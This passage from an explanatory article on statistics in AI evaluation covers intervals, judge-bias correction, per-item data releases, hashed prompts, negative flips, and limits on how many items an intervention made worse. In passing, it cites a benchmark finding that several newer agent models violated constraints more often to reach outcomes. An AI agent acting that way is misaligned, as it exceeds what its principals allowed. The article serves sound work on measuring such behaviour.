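The one-line version is accurate, but an operator with many Swahili-speaking users would be wrong to rely on it. The average increase in Swahili is uncertain because its interval barely excludes zero and the testers compared three groups. The evidence about single prompts is stronger, because 38 prompts crossed the threshold in both batches, and at most about seven unaffected prompts would do so by chance. The operator could use the vector for English and test Swahili further.

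Correcting for the judge's bias widens the interval, even with 32,000 answers, because in this example the judge and the human labellers disagree on about 6% of answers, and 300 labels per condition give only a rough estimate of the bias. The testers could narrow the interval most by having people label more answers.

### evalci and evalstats

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that can do much of this work from a per-item table. The table needs columns for the item, model and score, and can also include the subset and sample number. The library can read results from two widely used testing programs, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. Its six functions calculate intervals, compare two models on the same items, correct for many comparisons, handle clustered answers, estimate how many items a test needs, and write the result as a sentence with the difference, interval,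 p-value and number of items. Testers still have to calculate the tail figure and the share of prompts that got worse.

Chandrahas re-examined a published ranking of nine models on MMLU. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. But nobody had published the models' answers to individual questions, so Chandrahas had to rebuild the data from the average scores and treat the models as if they had answered different questions.

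Using an unpaired comparison may have decided the result. All three gaps had a corrected p-value of 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the scores of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison would cut the standard error by about 30% and make all three gaps significant. Chandrahas acknowledges that three significant gaps is an upper limit.

For small tests, evalci's intervals may be too narrow because it uses a bootstrap to calculate the interval for a paired difference. In Arawjo's simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items, bootstrap intervals were overconfident in almost all settings. On paired pass-or-fail data, none contained the true value as often as it should, even with 100 items. Arawjo's own package, evalstats, uses other methods for small samples and also shows how much each item's score varies between runs. However, it can't yet combine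 the correction for judge error with repeated runs, so testers with both kinds of data, as in the mock report, would have to combine them by hand. Arawjo also hasn't published a validation of its intervals for repeated runs.

### How often researchers report uncertainty

Many published evaluations lack even an error bar. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, and it covers only papers from 2024 or earlier. Didenko and colleagues also found that only three of 14 instruments for testing models' values came with reliability statistics.

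Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists that authors must submit with their papers. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced one in 2019 with an item on "clearly defined error bars", according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). The recent guidance, which *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reproduces, is more detailed. Authors should state which source of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

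Authors can follow all this guidance and still report only a mean and its standard error. Their answers also vary in quality. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) answers "yes" and gives the number of seeds for every condition, intervals calculated over problems, and the released outputs of each run. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also answers "yes" but omits error bars where they "would clutter the plots visually".

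The best evidence on whether checklists work comes from *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), which analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors who completed the checklists reported eight of ten items more often than in 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. The rates barely changed from one conference to the next.

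The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the later figures are authors' own claims. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors said their code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but reviewers could confirm this for only 27.7%. Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers whose authors answered "yes" to every item were accepted less often than the trend predicted, and suspect that some of those answers weren't accurate.

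### What other researchers found in per-item data

Released per-item results have exposed errors that averages hid. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with HELM's published records. On one reasoning test, the published answers from the Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the new run gave real answers with low scores. Someone who saw only the averages could have concluded from either run that the model was weak. On another test, the two runs used entirely different examples despite following the same recipe. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, and ordinary sampling noise could explain the rest.

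*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses item-level data to examine the tests. Its archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Scores on some MMLU questions had a correlation near or below zero with scores on the rest of the test, so models that did well overall did no better on these questions, and sometimes worse. The questions may have wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording.

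bAbI Task 15, a deduction test, asks which animal a character fears. Its 1,000 items fell into three clusters that largely matched the correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals they tend to name, as well as on how well they reason.

These cases show that per-item data help people find faulty runs and questions. The cases come from general benchmarks, not safety tests, and none led anyone to reverse a decision about releasing a model. No one has tested whether fuller reports lead to better safety decisions.

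### The cost of repeated runs

The mock experiment needs 40 times as many answers as a test that asks each prompt once in each condition. Testers could reduce the total from 32,000 answers to 8,600 by collecting 40 answers per condition for 100 randomly chosen prompts and one per condition for the other 300. The estimated share of prompts that got worse would then have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, enough to tell 10% from 30% but not from 5%.

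When even that would take too much computing, authors can explain why. The NeurIPS checklist, as reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), lets them answer "no" on error bars for this reason, and NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers in its evaluations track that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

Publishing scores costs much less than producing them, because the model has already given its answers and the remaining work is mostly converting, checking and uploading files. Publishing them can also save other people money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tests or repeated runs.

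### Harmful text and leaked questions

Safety testers often can't publish their prompts and outputs because these may contain working attacks or dangerous instructions, but they can still release part of the table.

| Release | What outsiders can do with it | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, groups and random item numbers, without text | Recalculate the figures in the mock report, or use another threshold | Whether the judge was right, or whether the prompts were really harmful |
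| The same scores with hashed prompts | Also find out whether two tests used the same prompts | The same two questions |
| Full text for approved researchers | Also find judge errors and faulty prompts | Outsiders without approval have to trust those who have it |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. Batzner and colleagues discovered from hashes that the two HELM runs had used different examples. The method matches only identical texts, since even an extra space changes the code.

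Hashes offer less protection when the prompts come from a public list, because an attacker could hash every prompt on the list, match the hashes to those in the table and learn which requests succeed most often. Testers can prevent this by computing the hashes with a secret key that they share only with trusted researchers.

Approved access gives researchers the most information, but only if the approval process works. NeurIPS requires authors in its evaluations track to make datasets available to reviewers without a personal request. In rare cases it allows restricted access for ethical or public-interest reasons, through an established and efficient approval process. If only the developer can approve access, it could turn away its critics, so an independent body would be better.

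Publishing test questions can spoil the test, because developers may train on them by accident or on purpose. The OpenEval paper argues that publication also makes it easier for developers to remove known questions from their training data, and for outsiders to investigate suspected leaks. Removing the questions depends on developers making the effort. The paper suggests holding some questions back, verifying who gets access, or publishing everything after a fixed delay. Safety testers could combine these by releasing scores without the text immediately, which reveals no questions, and releasing the harmless part of the text once they stop using the test.

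### Readers who need a ranking

Buyers and journalists often want to know which model is best, and they can't quickly tell from ten rows of results. A fuller report can still begin with the mean and a ranking. Arawjo's software puts models into rank bands, so models whose scores are statistically indistinguishable appear as tied, and readers don't have to interpret overlapping error bars.

A ranking can also be more stable than the scores behind it. Didenko and colleagues used their test of cultural values on 20 models, and also tested 11 of them in Russian and at a second temperature. The models kept broadly the same order when the role, topic, language or temperature changed, although their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Rankings on safety tests may be less stable, since changing the number of attempts or the judge has reversed the order of attacks and models. Testers can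 check this by ranking the models separately under each judge and in each group, and can publish any changes in order beside the main ranking.

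## Judging a published average without the per-item data

Most people who read about a safety result see an abstract or a news story rather than a per-item table. If the summary gives the average before and after an intervention, they can still work out limits on how many items got worse.

### Limits from two averages

Suppose a model behaves well on 60% of items before an intervention and 80% after it, with one pass-or-fail result per item each time. An item that got worse must have passed before and failed after. Since 60% of items passed before and only 20% failed after, between 0 and 20% of items got worse. The average rose 20 points, so the share that improved must be 20 points larger than the share that got worse, or between 20% and 40%.

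If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of good results before and after, the general limits are

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share made worse ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Two published averages limit the share of items that could have got worse. The limits follow from the Fréchet-Hoeffding inequalities, which restrict how often two events can occur together given how often each occurs. They are tight when nearly every result is good. If a model goes from 98% to 99%, at most 1% of items got worse. They are loosest around 50%. A model that scores 50% both times could have got worse on none of the items or on half of them. If a summary gives only the size of the gain, d, the upper limit is (1 − d)/2. For a 20-point gain this is 40%, because the model could have gone from 40% to 60%.

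Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives these limits for changes to online products and social programmes, where each person experiences only one of the two versions. People who see only a model's two averages face the same problem, even if the testers could compare the results item by item. More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the limits, but results for subgroups can. Suppose the overall rise from 60% to 80% combines two equal groups, one rising from 20% to 70% and the other falling from 100% to 90%. The share made worse is between 0 and 20% in the first group and exactly 10% in the second, so overall it is between 5% and 15%.

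Kallus applied this to an experiment with French jobseekers. Moving them from private to public job counselling would slightly raise the overall share back in work within six months. Without information about the participants, the lower limit on the share harmed by the move was zero. With that information, the limit and its confidence interval were above zero, so the move would leave some people worse off.

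### Where the true share tends to fall

The true share of items made worse reaches these limits only in extreme cases, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out. If the results before and after were unrelated, it would be p₀(1 − p₁), or 12% in the first example. It is usually lower, because easy items tend to stay easy.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports the counts needed to check this. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions given to two smaller models, then counted the test items that each model newly got right or wrong. The table shows five of their nine results, with the limits calculated from the averages alone.

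| Test | Model | Items | Correct before and after | Limits on items made worse | Estimate if unrelated | Items actually made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal classification | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 35, 34 | 1 to 15 | 10.7 | 9 |
| Legal classification | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 35, 36 | 0 to 13 | 9.3 | 6 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 17, 19 | 0 to 17 | 9.3 | 4 |
| Following instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 18, 28 | 0 to 14 | 6.0 | 2 |
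| Mathematics | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 16, 15 | 1 to 15 | 8.0 | 4 |

The true count was below the estimate every time, but it can also be higher. For example, if a model favours answer A before an intervention and answer B after it, the set of questions it gets right could change almost completely.

The limits apply to single pass-or-fail results, not to per-item rates. Suppose a model always behaves well on 60% of items and never on the rest. After the intervention, it behaves well 99% of the time on the first group and 51.5% of the time on the second. The average has risen from 60% to 80%, but 60% of items have become slightly less reliable, which is three times the upper limit of 20%. The limits don't apply to graded scores either. Kallus gives limits for those, but calculating them requires the full distribution of scores before and after the intervention.

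### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that an old model got right and its replacement gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice from different random starting points. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore produce negative flips on about 5.2% of the images without changing the average.

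They also showed that developers can reduce negative flips without improving the average. They added a training penalty for departing from the old model, with extra weight on images the old model got right. In one experiment, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. Someone who compared only the error rates would have preferred the version with nearly three times as many negative flips.

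Language models can also get worse on individual cases when they are updated. Mitra and Mahmud cite a study of toxicity detection in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse across updates to commercial models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips when the new model's overall gain was smaller, so a nearly unchanged average is poor evidence that few individual results changed. An update can also leave an answer correct but make it easier for an attacker to change. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip, and a test without attacks would miss it.

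Published negative flip rates aren't always comparable because papers use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all items, while Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items the old model got right. If the old model got 60% of items right and 12% of all items flipped from right to wrong, the rate is 12% by the first definition and 20% by the second.

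### Gains and losses that change with the seed

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds and tested it on 1,163 maths problems, with 128 answers to each problem before and after training. They counted a problem as gained or lost if its success rate ended clearly on the other side of 50%. One method, STaR, trains only on answers that match the answer key. It raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 60.6%, but the model lost 106 problems while gaining 149.

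Chance explains only a few of these changes. When Xu and colleagues ran the untrained model through the same procedure, with 128 answers per problem, it typically seemed to gain 10 problems and lose 8. With one answer per problem at temperature zero, it seemed to gain 100 and lose 120. Some of the changes that Mitra and Mahmud counted from single answers may therefore be noise.

A second method trains on the answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. Xu and colleagues trained with both methods using three seeds and compared the results on the same 175 problems.

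| Seed | STaR: gained, lost | Majority vote: gained, lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27, 19 | 20, 11 |
| 1 | 23, 17 | 19, 29 |
| 2 | 22, 10 | 18, 24 |

With majority voting, the model gained more problems than it lost under one training seed and lost more than it gained under the other two. Someone who had trained it once could have reported either result. These counts can't show how many problems a model would lose on an ordinary test, because the researchers chose problems that the model solved about half the time, where changes are most likely. The experiment also covered only mathematics and one family of models.

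### Six questions to ask of a summary

1. What did the testers average? The figure could be a share of answers, a share of items or an average grade. The limits above work only with one pass-or-fail result per item.
2. How many independent items and runs did they use? Xu and colleagues first found that self-training made a model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but they had used only 10 prompts, and the effect disappeared with 50.
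3. What does the interval cover? An interval over items can be enough for a claim about particular models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine newer models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour increased in four, and for Grok (up 22.8 points) and GPT (up 14.9) the paired intervals exclude zero. A claim about a training method also needs several seeds. In *Phantom Gains*, the ratio of lost to gained problems for majority voting had an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 over problems, but ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 over seeds.
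4. What did they drop? This includes items, failed runs and other results from which they picked the best.
5. What were the parts of any ratio? PGR has three, and even a simple percentage reduction has two. An intervention that "halved failures" made at most 1% of items worse if failures fell from 2% to 1%, but possibly 30% if they fell from 60% to 30%.
6. Which judge did they use, in which version and with which instructions? *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that grade search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but wrongly graded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had graded correctly. For another Gemini update, this share was 4.8% with one set of grading instructions and 11.5% with another.

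When a report leaves out the number of items and runs, that omission should usually lower confidence more than any other. Readers can use those numbers and the pass rate to calculate a rough confidence interval and work out how much the dropped items could matter. Without them, even a large effect could come from ten prompts or one lucky training run. For claims about rare failures, missing information about the judge matters more, because most of its flags may be wrong.

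### The questions applied to a privacy claim

Mitra and Mahmud's largest gain came on PUPA, a privacy test in which a small model removes private details from a user's request before sending it to a more capable outside model. With better instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy rose by 26.3 points, from 44.7% to 71.1%.

The average is the share of items that pass, meaning those where (quality + 1 − leakage)/2 is at least 0.7. Quality and leakage each run from 0 to 1, so an answer with perfect quality passes even with a leakage of 0.6. The pass rate could therefore rise because the answers got better, even if just as much private information leaked. Anyone who cares mainly about privacy would need the leakage scores separately.

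The test had 38 items, and GPT-5 wrote the new instructions in a single optimisation run. The main results table gives no interval. The number of items passed rose from 17 to 27, so the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 5 to 48 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The paper also reports that ten items improved and none got worse, which allows a paired interval of about 12 to 40 points. Neither interval accounts for how much the gain would vary if GPT-5 rewrote the instructions again.

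The provider had blocked two of the original 40 items. Even if both had passed before the procedure and failed after it, the gain would have been 20 points, so the blocked items can't account for it. The choice of result matters more, because this was the largest gain among nine results, two of which were losses. On the same test with GPT-4o-mini, the same procedure gained 10.5 points, with seven items improving and three getting worse.

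The claim gives both pass rates, not just their ratio, so readers can see whether the starting rate was small. Elsewhere, the paper puts the average gain on test items at about 61% of the gain on the items used to choose the instructions, but the averages it reports, 5.2 and 7.9 points, give 66%.

GPT-5 both wrote the new instructions and judged the quality of the answers, so the instructions may partly favor the kind of answers GPT-5 rates highly. People could check this by reading all 76 answers.

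The two pass rates alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 29% of items getting worse. The item counts show that none did, although with 38 items the true share that gets worse could be as high as about 8%. There is good evidence that these instructions raised GPT-4.1 Mini's pass rate on this test, but much weaker evidence that they protect privacy, because the pass rate mixes leakage with quality.
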